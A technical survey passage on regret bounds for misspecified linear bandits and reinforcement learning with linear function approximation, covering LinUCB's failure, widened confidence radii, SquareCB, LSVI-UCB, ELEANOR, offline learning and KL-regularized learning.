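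Maran and Szepesvári reduce the linear term to order εT, up to logarithmic factors, under conditions that the widely used Matérn kernels meet. Their algorithm divides the input space into cubes, fits a separate model in each, and splits a cube into smaller ones once it contains enough observations. Fitting separate models prevents a deviation in one region from distorting predictions in a distant one, which can happen when a single model covers the whole space.

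For a fixed set of randomly drawn inputs, the general limit on how much the fitting procedure can amplify a bounded deviation is the square root of the kernel's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of features that the data can determine at a given level of smoothing. For one-dimensional periodic kernels that give less weight to higher frequencies, the amplification grows only logarithmically. If a kernel's weights fall like 1/i², reducing the smoothing parameter from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ increases the general limit tenfold but only doubles the logarithmic one. A low effective dimension alone does not ensure logarithmic growth, since the paper also constructs kernels whose amplification reaches the general limit.

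None of these improvements removes the εT term. This term is in general unavoidable under uniform error, but it can disappear when the suboptimality gaps are large compared with the errors.

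## Choosing the exploration bonus when the error is known or unknown

When the available actions change from round to round, as in a contextual bandit, phased elimination no longer works. The usual approach is to score each available action by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The ordinary bonus covers only random noise, but under misspecification it also has to cover the model's systematic error, whose size the designer may not know.

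### How LinUCB explores

LinUCB fits weights θ̂ by least squares to all past rounds and plays the available action with the highest score:

score(x) = θ̂·x + β·√(xᵀG⁻¹x), where G = I + Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ

The sum runs over the actions played so far, and the identity matrix I keeps G invertible in early rounds. The square root, called the width at x, is again large when the actions played so far cover the direction of x badly. The confidence radius β converts the width into a bonus. Lattimore and colleagues give the ordinary radius as

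β = 1 + √(2 log T + d log(1 + T/d))

If rewards are exactly linear, then with high probability every action's score is at least its true reward. LinUCB plays the action with the highest score, so that action's true reward falls short of the best available by at most twice its own bonus. A large loss therefore requires a large width, and playing the action shrinks that width.

### Why the ordinary bonus can fail

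Lattimore and colleagues show that this argument fails under misspecification, using an example with two features and no noise. In the first half of the run, the learner has one action per round, which alternates between the features (ε, 0) and (0, ε). In the second half, it chooses between (2, 1) and (0, 0). The linear part of the reward has weights (1/2, −1/2), but the rewards of the first two actions deviate from it by −ε and +ε, which makes them −ε/2 and ε/2. Least squares therefore gives weights close to (−1/2, 1/2), which have the opposite signs to the true ones.

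The action (2, 1) is worth 1/2, but the fitted model predicts −1/2. The action (0, 0) is worth 0, with a prediction of 0 and no bonus. With ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bonus for (2, 1) has fallen to 0.37 by the end of the first half, which gives a score of −0.13. LinUCB then plays (0, 0) in all the remaining 500,000 rounds and loses 250,000 in total, or T/4. (The appendix prints T/2, but its own numbers give T/4.)

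A smaller ε does not reduce this loss. It only delays the point at which the bonus becomes too small, so no bound proportional to ε can hold for the unmodified algorithm. The loss comes from extrapolation. When an action's only nonzero feature equals ε, a deviation of ε in its reward shifts the estimated weight by 1, and the prediction for (2, 1) multiplies that shift. Repeating the small actions shrinks the bonus without reducing the error.

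### Widening the radius

The fix is to add √k·ε to the radius after k rounds. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) obtains this rule as the one-step case of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

1. **Effect on one prediction.** Past deviations shift the prediction at x by xᵀG⁻¹Σₛ xₛΔₛ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the width at x times the length of the part of the deviations that a linear function can fit. That part cannot be longer than the whole list of deviations, and k numbers of size at most ε have a combined length of at most √k·ε.
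2. **Loss in one round.** With the wider radius, the score of every action is at least its true reward minus ε. The action played is therefore worse than the best available one by at most 2(β + √k·ε) times its width, plus 2ε.
3. **Sum over all rounds.** The widths of the actions played add up to at most about √(dT), because each play in a new direction reduces later widths in that direction. Multiplying this sum by √T·ε gives ε√d·T.

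Since β is of order √d, the noise part contributes d√T. The total regret is of order d√T + ε√d·T up to logarithmic factors, the same as for a fixed infinite action set. This bound holds even though the learner cannot choose which features it measures. A single prediction can be off by far more than ε√d, as in the example above, but Zanette and colleagues argue that such errors cannot persist, because playing the badly predicted action reveals its reward.

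The first step also explains why covering the noise takes a radius of only about √d, while covering the deviations takes √k·ε. Random noise is spread across all k dimensions of the data, so a linear function with d weights can fit only a small part of it. Deviations can line up with the features, in which case least squares fits them completely.

For the recommender with d = 50 and ε = 0.01, the ordinary radius at 10,000 rounds is 17.8 and the addition is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The widened radius is 18.8, an increase of about 6%. The addition matters more later. The table shows both parts of the bonus for an action of typical width, √(d/k), with T set to k in the formula for β:

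| Rounds k | Ordinary radius | Added radius | Ordinary bonus | Added bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.8 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.9 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 100,000,000 | 28.6 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The added bonus stays at ε√d = 0.07 while the ordinary bonus shrinks, and the two are equal at about 6.7 million rounds. The earlier estimate of 500,000 rounds left out constants and logarithms.

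Lattimore and colleagues propose a more precise addition, ε·Σₛ|xᵀG⁻¹xₛ|, which sums how strongly each past round influences the prediction at x. It is never larger than √k·ε times the width. In their example, it is about 3.0 for the action (2, 1), compared with 3.2 for the simpler rule, and both cover the prediction error of 1. It takes more computation because the sum runs over all past rounds for every available action.

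Both rules need a value for ε. If the designer enters 0.05 for the recommender when the true error is 0.01, the bound on permanent loss rises from 0.07 to 0.35 per round. If the value is too small, the proof no longer applies, and unmodified LinUCB is the extreme case, with ε set to zero. Zanette and colleagues note that these failures require an adversarial pattern of deviations, and they expect the algorithm to do well on less pathological problems. They add that much better results are possible when the deviation depends only on the context. Such a deviation raises or lowers the rewards of all available actions equally, so it does not change which action is best.

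### Exploring with a regression model

The designer cannot measure ε directly during the run because ε depends on the rewards of actions the learner has never played. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether any algorithm for changing action sets could match their bound without knowing ε. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) answered that question in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* with an algorithm they first published in 2020.

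They start from SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in 2020 for problems with a fixed number A of actions. SquareCB uses any online regression method that predicts rewards from the context and updates after each observation. Instead of adding bonuses, it randomises. Each action other than the one with the highest prediction gets probability

1/(A + γ·gap)

where the gap is how far its predicted reward lies below the highest prediction. The top action gets the remaining probability. Suppose three actions have predicted rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With γ = 100, SquareCB plays them with probabilities of about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With γ = 10, the probabilities are 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14. A larger γ therefore means less exploration.

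The analysis relates regret to prediction error. Up to constants, the expected loss over T rounds is at most

AT/γ + γ(R + ε²T) + εT

Here R is the regression method's own regret, the amount by which its total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class. For linear functions, R is of order d log T. The first term is the regret from exploring, and the second is the regret from relying on imperfect predictions. They balance at γ = √(AT/(R + ε²T)), which gives a regret of order √(AT·R) + ε√A·T. The paper's formula for γ has ε in place of ε²T, but the bound requires ε²T. γ should never exceed √A/ε, however long the run.

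For large or infinite action sets, Foster and colleagues replace A with d. Their version draws actions from a distribution that favours high predictions but also spreads the played features across many directions, with the spread measured by the logarithm of a determinant. If all predictions are equal, this distribution is an optimal experimental design for the actions available in that round. The time per round grows in proportion to the number of available actions.

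A wrong guess for ε does less harm here than in LinUCB. If the designer tunes the algorithm to an error level ε′ instead of the true ε, the linear term is of order

(ε′/ε + ε/ε′)·ε√d·T

Overestimating or underestimating the error by a factor of ten multiplies the linear term in SquareCB's regret bound by about five. SquareCB keeps a positive probability on every action, so underestimating the error makes it learn too slowly about the actions it rarely chooses but doesn't rule them out.

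### Running copies at different error levels

Because of this tolerance, a coarse grid of guesses is enough. Foster and colleagues run about log T copies of the algorithm, or 15 for five million rounds, tuned to error levels of e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on. For the recommender's error of 0.01, the fifth copy, tuned to 0.0067, is close enough. A master bandit algorithm, whose actions are the copies, selects one copy per round. That copy chooses the action and learns from the reward.

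A copy improves only when the master selects it. After a few bad early rounds, the master could select a good copy too rarely for it to collect the data it needs to recover. To correct for this, each copy gives more weight to observations from rounds in which its chance of selection was low, which keeps its estimates unbiased but makes them noisier. If the lowest selection probability so far is 1/ρ, the learning term in the copy's regret grows by a factor of √ρ.

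Foster and colleagues cancel this factor by using a master whose regret bound contains a negative term proportional to √ρ. They have to set the size of this term in advance, which in most problems would require knowing the best copy's regret. Here √ρ multiplies only the learning term, which depends on d, T and R but not on ε, so they can tune the master without knowing the error.

For linear contextual bandits, the result is

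Reg(T) ≤ C [ d√T·log T + ε√d·T ]

Adapting to an unknown error multiplies the first term by √(log T), which is about 4 for five million rounds, and the second by a constant. The bound holds for any sequence of contexts and action sets fixed in advance. It uses an average of the squared errors over the rounds, which is never larger than the uniform error. The bound is on expected regret, so a single run can do considerably worse.

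The method can also reduce the amplification factor when each round offers few actions. Suppose a news site describes articles with 500 features but offers only 20 articles per round. Twenty points span at most 19 dimensions around their average, so the linear term can have a factor of √19 ≈ 4.4 instead of √500 ≈ 22. Foster and colleagues prove such a bound for the average dimension of the action sets. The learner doesn't need to know this average dimension either.

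Two later methods do not need a master algorithm. *A Parameter-Free Algorithm for Misspecified Linear Contextual Bandits* (Takemura et al., 2021) proves a high-probability bound of order √(dT log A) + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors, for A actions per round. When A is moderate, the learning term is smaller by a factor of about √d. The method of Krishnamurthy et al. (2021) uses ordinary regression on batches of past data and returns to a safe earlier policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing regret. It suits engineers who already retrain a regression model periodically.

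### Testing for linearity first

An earlier approach was to decide once whether to trust the features. Ghosh and colleagues motivate it by showing that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on every linear problem must have regret that grows linearly in T on some problem where only one action departs from linearity.

The proof uses a linear problem with about √T actions. An algorithm with regret of order √T can play clearly inferior actions only about √T times in total, so it plays at least one of them only a few times. If that action's reward is raised until the action is the best, the algorithm still almost never plays it, so with constant probability it receives the same rewards as before and behaves in the same way. With a million rounds and a thousand actions, the algorithm could fail to play the best action in almost every round, while UCB without features would have a regret of order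 √(AT), or about 32,000.

This result does not conflict with the bound of Foster and colleagues. Changing one reward by a constant amount makes ε a constant, and the term ε√d·T then allows linear regret. An algorithm that adapts to ε incurs no more regret than the misspecified linear model requires, but it need not detect when a method without features would do better.

Ghosh and colleagues try to make that choice with a test. Their algorithm plays d + 1 actions k times each, fits a linear model to the first d, and predicts the reward of the last. If the prediction interval overlaps the interval from direct measurement, it plays OFUL, another name for LinUCB, for the rest of the run. Otherwise it switches to UCB, which ignores the features. (The rule printed in the paper has these two cases reversed.) The test works if the deviations are spread over most actions, so that almost any choice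 of d + 1 actions reveals them. If only one action among many deviates, the sample will probably miss it.

One experiment used data from Yahoo's Learning to Rank Challenge, with 20,000 rows grouped into 500 actions with 50 features. A linear fit to the average ratings had a mean error of 0.15 and a maximum error of 0.67, compared with a mean reward of 1.13. With k = 70, the test detected the misspecification after 3,570 rounds, and the algorithm switched to UCB. With k = 10, the test wrongly accepted linearity, and the algorithm had OFUL's high regret. The outcome depends on having few enough actions for UCB to learn about each one. For the recommender, detecting deviations of 0.01 would take about 1/0.01² = 10,000 plays of each of 51 items, or about 510,000 rounds. UCB would then have to explore a million items separately.

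### Contexts with a regular pattern

Stronger guarantees are possible when the contexts follow a stable random process. Each weight vector θ defines a policy that plays the action with the highest θ·x in each round's action set. Averaging the features of the actions this policy plays gives a single vector that can represent the policy as a fixed action. The contextual problem then becomes a linear bandit with a fixed action set, so phased elimination applies again. Hanna and colleagues used this reduction in 2023 for contexts drawn independently in each round.

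*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* extends it to contexts that follow a Markov chain, where the current action set depends on the previous one. The learner withholds each reward from the underlying bandit algorithm for a number of rounds proportional to log T, so that the chain has time to forget the state in which the learner made its choice. With a constant mixing rate and an unknown ε, the regret is of order

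d√(T log T) + ε√d·T·log T

with high probability. Compared with the bound of Foster and colleagues, the first term is smaller by √(log T) and the second larger by log T. As with a fixed action set, knowing ε removes the extra logarithm.

The paper tests the method on a vehicle-tracking task in which the learner selects up to three of nine microphones. The linear model has 25 features, and its error in predicting the true utility is at most 0.125 in 99% of cases and 0.316 at worst. With the worst error, ε√d is 1.58, close to the maximum possible utility of 1.65, so the linear term makes the bound almost uninformative. The method still ended with lower regret than ordinary LinUCB, which is evidence that the worst-case bound is pessimistic on such data. The experiment does not test the theorem directly, because it used a variant of LinUCB instead of phased elimination to save computation.

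The same reduction also makes misspecification bounds useful when the learner doesn't know the distribution of contexts. The learner must then estimate the average feature vectors, which introduces an error that a bandit algorithm can handle if it tolerates misspecification. Because the error shrinks as data accumulates, its total contribution to the regret grows like √T rather than T. According to the same paper, van Erven and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to adversarial linear contextual bandits, in which the reward function may change from round to round while the action sets remain random. Their algorithm's regret is of order √T times a polynomial in d, without knowledge of the context distribution.

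For general model classes, *Taming the Monster Every Context* reduces how often the learner must refit its model. Its algorithm trains on one batch of data, uses the result to choose actions throughout the next batch, and doubles the batch length each time. Five million rounds need about 22 fits, or about five if the designer knows the number of rounds and uses a faster schedule. The paper extends the misspecification guarantee of Krishnamurthy and colleagues from a small set of discrete actions to large action sets with linear rewards in each context. Its main guarantee requires contexts drawn independently from one distribution, whereas Foster and colleagues allow arbitrary sequences.

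### When the learner must list every good action

In some tasks, the learner cannot adapt to an unknown ε. Suppose the recommender must list all items within 0.1 of the best, with 95% confidence that the list is correct. Without an upper limit on ε, the reward of an unmeasured item could deviate from the linear model by any amount, so the learner has to test all million items about as thoroughly as if they had no features. With a known limit of 0.01, it can rule out items whose predicted rewards are clearly too low.

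Regret bounds avoid this problem because they do not require the learner to certify anything. If the learner overlooks an excellent item whose reward raises the uniform error to 0.25, the linear term rises to 0.25 × √50 ≈ 1.8 per round. The bound still holds at that level, whether or not the learner detects the error, but it guarantees nothing. Even with an adaptive algorithm, a designer who wants to state in advance how much reward the system can lose needs an upper bound on ε from another source.

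### Signs of a badly chosen bonus

When the bonus is too small, the learner settles early on a few actions, and separate runs may settle on different ones with different average rewards. Prediction errors on the learner's own data don't reliably reveal this problem. In the example of Lattimore and colleagues, LinUCB predicts a reward of 0 for (0, 0) and observes 0 in every round of the second half, even though another action has a reward of 1/2. A more reliable check is to choose actions at random in a small share of rounds, such as 1%, and compare their average rewards with their scores. If groups of similar actions repeatedly have average rewards above their scores, the bonus is too small.

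When the bonus is too large, the learner keeps playing actions it has already measured well and found inferior. Many scores also exceed the highest possible reward, so the bonuses rather than the predictions determine the ranking. The theoretical radius often makes the bonus this large early in a run. For the recommender at 10,000 rounds, the ordinary bonus alone is 1.26 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Practitioners therefore often use a smaller multiplier. The vehicle-tracking experiment used a multiplier of 2, while the formula for the ordinary radius gives about 18.

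The trend over time helps identify which part of the radius is too large. The share of rounds with inferior actions still falls as the widths shrink if β is too large, but levels off if the assumed ε is too large. For example, when two actions have unrelated features and rewards that differ by 0.2, LinUCB with the widened radius and an assumed ε of 0.05 keeps playing the worse action in about 4% of rounds, however long it runs. With an assumed ε of 0.01, the share is about 0.2%.

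## Bounds for reinforcement learning with approximate value functions

In a bandit, a wrong prediction affects only the choice in the current round. In an episode of H steps, an action also influences which states the learner reaches later, so the learner has to predict all the reward still to come. It usually computes these predictions backwards from the last step, basing each step's predictions on those for the next step. Approximation errors can therefore build up, and the linear term depends on the episode length as well as the number of features.

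### Planning backwards with fitted functions

The action-value function Q_t(s, a) is the expected reward from step t onwards after action a in state s. A learner that knew the environment could compute the best Q_t from the best Q_{t+1} with the Bellman operator 𝒯_t:

(𝒯_t Q_{t+1})(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q_{t+1}(s′, a′) ]

Here r_t is the average reward and s′ is the random next state. Least-squares value iteration (LSVI) approximates this calculation using data. It labels every past visit to step t with the observed reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state. It then fits a linear function of the features φ_t(s, a) to these labels and moves back to step t − 1.

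Each fit adds its own error and carries forward the error from the previous one. If the carried error stays the same size, ten steps with an error of δ each add up to 10δ. But if each fit multiplied the carried error by √d, the amplification factor for linear bandits, ten steps with d = 50 features would multiply it by 50⁵, or about 300 million. A useful bound needs an assumption that rules out this multiplication, and different assumptions lead to different measures of distance from the true environment.

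### Three distances and how they relate

Jin and colleagues measure the true environment's distance from a linear MDP. In a linear MDP, the average reward is linear in the features, and so is the probability of each next state: P_t(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_t(s′). The learner is given φ but not μ_t, which can have different weights for every next state. An MDP is ζ-approximately linear if, at every state and action, the transition distribution is within ζ of this form in total variation and the average reward is within ζ of a linear function.

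Du and colleagues used the error in policy values as the distance in their tree example. It is the smallest ε such that, for every policy and step, some linear function of the features predicts the policy's action values to within ε for every state and action.

Zanette and colleagues use the inherent Bellman error:

𝓘 = max over t of sup_θ′ inf_θ sup_(s,a) | φ_t(s, a)·θ − (𝒯_t Q_θ′)(s, a) |

Q_θ′ is the linear function with weights θ′ at step t + 1. Both θ and θ′ range over weights whose predictions stay within fixed limits, such as −1 and 1. The quantity is the largest error over all states and actions when the class fits, as well as it can, the backward step of the function whose step is hardest to fit. With H = 1, this is the uniform error of a bandit.

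A small ζ makes the other two distances small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward after any step is at most H − 1. An error of ζ in the transition distribution therefore changes the expected future reward by at most (H − 1)ζ, and the error in the immediate reward adds at most ζ. Each policy's values are thus within Hζ of some linear function, and the inherent Bellman error is of the same order.

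Zanette and colleagues show with a corridor example that the converse fails. The learner starts in the middle, with N positions on either side, and can step left, step right or stay. The only rewards are at the two ends, and the episode is just long enough to reach one of them if the learner never pauses or turns back. Two features are enough to represent every policy's values exactly as linear functions. One marks a step to the right by a learner that has always moved right, and the other marks a step to the left by a learner that has always moved left. Every other action has value zero, because it makes both ends unreachable. The inherent Bellman error is therefore zero, yet a linear MDP would need a number of features that grows with N.

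Neither of the two weaker conditions implies the other. A two-step problem with a single feature illustrates both directions:

- In the first step, two actions have the same feature value of 1 and lead to different states. In each of those states, one action has a feature value of 1 and a reward of 1, and another has 0 for both. The inherent Bellman error is zero because the best continuation is equally good in both states. But a policy that takes the good action in only one of them gives the two first actions values of 1 and 0, and no linear function can tell these actions apart.
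- Now set all rewards to zero, and leave each second-step state with a single action, whose feature value is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Every policy is worth zero, so the features represent all policy values perfectly. The class also contains functions that assign different values to the two states, however, and no linear function fits their backward step.

The inherent Bellman error measures how well the class can approximate the Bellman optimality backup of any function in the class, including functions that are not the value function of any policy. The error in policy values measures how well the class can approximate the true value function of every policy, including policies that no weight vector would produce. A small error of one kind therefore doesn't guarantee a small error of the other.

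### LSVI-UCB and its bonus at every state

LSVI-UCB, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, adds an exploration bonus to LSVI. In each episode it does the following:

1. Set the predicted value after the last step to zero.
2. For each step from H back to 1, fit weights by least squares to the observed rewards plus the predicted values of the next states.
3. Add a bonus of β times the width at (s, a), and cap the result at H.
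4. Play the episode, taking the action with the highest prediction in each state.

In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are linear in the features, so the expected next value is also linear in them, whatever function assigns the values. The result of the backward step therefore stays in the linear class, even though the bonus and the cap make the predictions nonlinear.

Under misspecification, the radius in episode k is

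β_k = c·H·( d√ι + ζ√(kd) )

where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. As in the widened version of LinUCB, one part covers noise and the other covers deviations, and the designer has to know ζ. The noise part is of order d instead of √d because the labels depend on a value function that the learner computed from the same data. The guarantee has to hold for every value function the algorithm could produce, and each of these contains a bonus that depends on a d × d matrix. With high probability, this radius gives the regret bound already stated for linear MDPs, √(d³H³T) + ζ·d·H·T up to logarithmic factors, with T = KH for K episodes. The running time is of order d²·A·K·T for A actions and does not depend on the number of states. Although ζ is a distance between transition distributions, LSVI-UCB does not estimate these distributions. It needs only the expected values of the functions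 it plans with, which is why Jin and colleagues regard it as model-free.

### ELEANOR and its global optimisation

The bonus can cause large errors under the weaker assumption of a low inherent Bellman error. That assumption limits the fitting error only when the next step's value function is in the linear class. The bonus is the square root of a quadratic function of the features, so adding it to a prediction usually gives a function outside the class. There may then be no linear function that fits the backward step well, and the errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

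ELEANOR, the algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, explores without leaving the class. It shifts the fitted weights instead of adding a bonus at each state. At the start of each episode, it chooses the shifts for all H steps together so as to maximise the predicted value of the initial state, subject to these constraints:

- The weights θ̂_t are the least-squares fit to labels computed with the shifted weights of step t + 1.
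- The shifted weights are θ̂_t + ξ_t, where the size of ξ_t is at most √α_t in the norm defined by the data matrix.
- The predictions from the shifted weights stay within the fixed limits.

In episode k, the radius √α_t has a noise term of order √d_t (d_t is the number of features at step t), a misspecification term of √k·𝓘, and a small regularisation term. ELEANOR then plays the action with the highest prediction in each state. The same shift applies to every state at a given step, and raising the prediction in one state may lower it in another. The plan is therefore optimistic about the initial state, which is enough for the regret bound, but not necessarily about later states.

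The proof has four parts:

1. **Optimism at the start.** The permitted shifts are large enough to cancel the effects of noise and deviations. The best linear approximation of the optimal value function therefore satisfies the constraints. Each backward step costs this approximation at most 𝓘, so the predicted value of the initial state is at least the optimal value minus H𝓘.
2. **Error in one step.** The prediction at step t differs from the exact backward step by at most 𝓘 plus the width times (√k·𝓘 + √α_t + √β_t), where √β_t is the noise part of the radius.
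3. **Sum over the episode.** The gap between predicted and actual value at step t is at most the one-step error plus the expected gap at step t + 1. The errors therefore add up instead of multiplying.
4. **Sum over episodes.** As in the LinUCB proof, adding up the widths turns the radius into regret, here √d_t·𝓘·K from misspecification and d_t·√K from noise.

With high probability, the regret over K episodes is of order

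Σ_t d_t·√K + Σ_t √d_t·𝓘·K

up to logarithmic factors. Each step contributes the same two terms as a linear bandit.

Zanette and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound by chaining hard linear bandits, one per step. For some features, every algorithm has regret of at least the same order on some MDP with inherent Bellman error 𝓘. The construction relies on the hidden-action argument of Du and colleagues, so, as in a bandit, the linear loss persists only if the number of states or actions grows with the length of the run.

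### The two bounds on a common scale

Suppose there are 50 features at every step, the episode has 10 steps and the error is 0.01. The papers scale rewards differently. Jin and colleagues let the reward in each step range from 0 to 1, so an episode is worth up to 10. Zanette and colleagues require action values of at most 1 in size, so with non-negative rewards an episode is worth up to 1. With constants and logarithms ignored, the linear terms are:

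| | LSVI-UCB | ELEANOR |
|---|---|---|
| What the error of 0.01 measures | Transition distributions and rewards (ζ) | One backward step (𝓘) |
| Linear term per episode | ζdH² = 50 | H√d·𝓘 = 0.71 |
| Largest possible loss per episode | 10 | 1 |
| Linear term as a share of that loss | 5 | 0.71 |

LSVI-UCB's linear term is five times the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing at any number of episodes. It becomes informative only if ζ is below 1/(dH) = 0.002. ELEANOR's linear term is somewhat below the largest possible loss. Its learning term falls to the size of its linear term after 500,000 episodes, and the sum of the two drops below 1 after about 2.9 million.

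The two shares differ by a factor of √50 ≈ 7. The comparison is fair because dividing all rewards by 10 turns an error of ζ into an inherent Bellman error of about ζ on the smaller scale. The linear term is smaller by a factor of √d, which Zanette and colleagues attribute to a more careful projection argument. The learning term is also smaller by a factor of √d, because planning without bonuses keeps the set of possible value functions simple.

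An inherent Bellman error is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies 𝓘 by 10, although the environment and the features are the same. An error of 0.01 is 1% of the range if the total reward per episode can reach 1, but 0.1% if it can reach 10.

### Computing the plan

ELEANOR's bound limits the reward lost but not the computing time. The labels at each step depend on the best action under the next step's shifted weights, which are also unknowns in the optimisation. The problem is therefore not convex, and Zanette and colleagues left open how to solve it efficiently.

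Later work has solved special cases, mostly those with zero inherent Bellman error, a condition known as linear Bellman completeness. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for any constant number of actions, though its running time grows exponentially with that number. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) treats environments with deterministic transitions. It also allows a positive inherent Bellman error, which adds two terms to the regret bound, both linear in T. Its algorithm needs a solver that can maximise a linear function over the features of all states and actions, which may be impractical in a large state space.

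*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) removes that requirement. Its algorithm only has to find the best action in a given state, which is easy when there are few actions. It works through the episode step by step and builds a small set of policies whose features span all the directions that any policy can reach. It then uses data from these policies to estimate the rewards and plan. The transitions must be deterministic, though the initial state and the rewards may be random, and the guarantee assumes an inherent Bellman error of zero. The general problem, with random transitions and many actions, was still open in July 2026.

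The linear term can also appear in regret bounds for algorithms that do not explore. In an exogenous MDP, the randomness comes from factors the learner's actions do not affect, such as demand or prices. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) analyses a version of LSVI that always follows its current estimates in such problems. The algorithm's regret bound still includes a term proportional to K times the inherent Bellman error.

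### Policy iteration with a simulator

A simulator that can start from any state and action lets the learner choose its measurements, as in a linear bandit with a fixed action set. Lattimore and colleagues use such a simulator for problems without a fixed end, in which a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so this quantity replaces the episode length. They assume that linear functions approximate every policy's action values to within ε.

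The algorithm first computes a near-optimal experimental design over the features of all state-action pairs. It then repeats three steps. It simulates the current policy many times from each pair in the core set, fits a linear function to the average returns, and switches to the policy that is best according to this function. With high probability, the final policy's value at every state falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

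ε√d/(1 − γ)²

The factor √d arises as in the bandit proof. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors accumulating over successive policies, and the other comes from acting on an imperfect value function at every later step. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the squared dependence on 1/(1 − γ) cannot be improved.

With γ = 0.9, d = 50 and ε = 0.01, the expression is 7.1, which is again 0.71 of the largest possible value. That value is now 10, so an error of 0.01 is ten times smaller relative to the range than in the ELEANOR calculation. With the proof's constants included, the bound is about 200, far above the largest possible value.

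The sample size is also large. For a failure probability of 5%, the theorem prescribes 27 rounds of policy improvement. Each round needs about 6.3 million simulations of 70 steps from each of up to 289 core pairs, for a total of about 3.5 trillion simulated steps. This total does not depend on the number of states, but computing the design requires examining the features of every state-action pair before the simulations begin.

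### Nonlinear value functions

In practice, the value function is often a neural network. Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, extend LSVI with bonuses to general function classes and prove a regret bound of poly(dH)·√T, where d combines the eluder dimension of the class with the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate all its members. For a linear class, both quantities scale linearly with the number of features, up to logarithmic factors.

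They assume that the Bellman backup of any next-step value function is in the class, even if the next-step function is not. This is stronger than assuming zero inherent Bellman error, which concerns only next-step functions in the class. The assumption holds in every linear MDP, and it allows exploration bonuses for the same reason as in LSVI-UCB.

The bonus at a state-action pair is the largest difference there between functions that fit the past data about equally well. The algorithm computes the bonus from a small sample that favours observations on which functions in the class differ most. Using the whole dataset would make the set of possible value functions too complex for the proof. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* also gives regret bounds for classes that satisfy the assumption only approximately.

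The assumption is plausible for a very flexible network, but flexibility also increases the eluder dimension, so a richer class may reduce misspecification and still weaken the bound. The method is efficient only if the learner can solve the regression problems and test whether past observations determine a new prediction. Both have standard solutions for a linear class.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

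In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a dataset and cannot try anything new. The loss then no longer grows in proportion to the error. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare the learned policy with any policy that the data cover well, meaning that the policy's average features lie in directions that the dataset contains. With n observations, the expected loss is at most of order

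C·poly(d, H)·( √𝓘 + 1/√n )

where C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. They also prove a lower bound of order √𝓘 + 1/√n that holds even with two features, two steps and four actions. An inherent Bellman error of 0.01 thus enters as 0.1, and halving the loss requires a quarter of the error.

The lower bound relies on a reward weight that the data do not determine. In a simplified version, two actions in the second step have values of +1 and −1 on one feature and almost equal values on another. The dataset determines the weight on the second feature but not on the first. A policy that chooses at random between the actions is well covered, because the first feature averages out to zero. A learner that maximises the known part of the reward always picks one of the two actions, and an error of order 𝓘 in the features is enough to change which one it picks. The unknown weight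 can then make that action the worse one, causing a loss of order 1.

Choosing actions more randomly protects the learner against this reversal but gives up reward in states where one action is clearly better according to the known feature. If σ is the amount of randomness, the total loss of reward is roughly σ + 𝓘/σ, which reaches its minimum of 2√𝓘 at σ = √𝓘. The algorithm of Golowich and Moitra applies the same idea by adding random noise of order √𝓘 to its weights before selecting an action.

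An online learner can try the doubtful action and observe the reward, so it does not face this trade-off in the same form. A dataset that covers the whole state space also restores a loss proportional to 𝓘. The comparison policy in the lower bound is not optimal, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the square root is necessary when the data cover an optimal policy.

The upper bound does not apply to the running example, although the lower bound does. The upper bound requires 𝓘 to be below a small constant times 1/(H²d³), even under the most favourable limit on the weights. For 50 features and 10 steps, that is less than 8 × 10⁻⁸, while the error in the example is 0.01.

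### Learning with a penalty for leaving a reference policy

Developers often fine-tune language models with a reward from which they subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, divided by a parameter η, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this objective is random. It chooses each action with probability proportional to

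π_ref(a | s)·exp(η·Q(s, a))

where π_ref is the reference policy and Q includes future penalties.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* analyses a version of LSVI for this objective. Over T episodes, the misspecification term in its regret bound is of order η·H³·T·ζ². The error ζ is squared, as in the paper's bandit bound, because the penalised objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the predicted values changes the policy slightly and barely lowers the objective. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the term is 0.1η per episode, compared with a maximum total reward of 10 per episode.

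The analysis assumes that the function classes are finite, the noise is light-tailed and the learner knows ζ. The error condition is uniform over states and actions, but it covers only the backward steps that the algorithm takes, rather than those from every function in the class. The paper notes that a KL penalty may not protect a learner from heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

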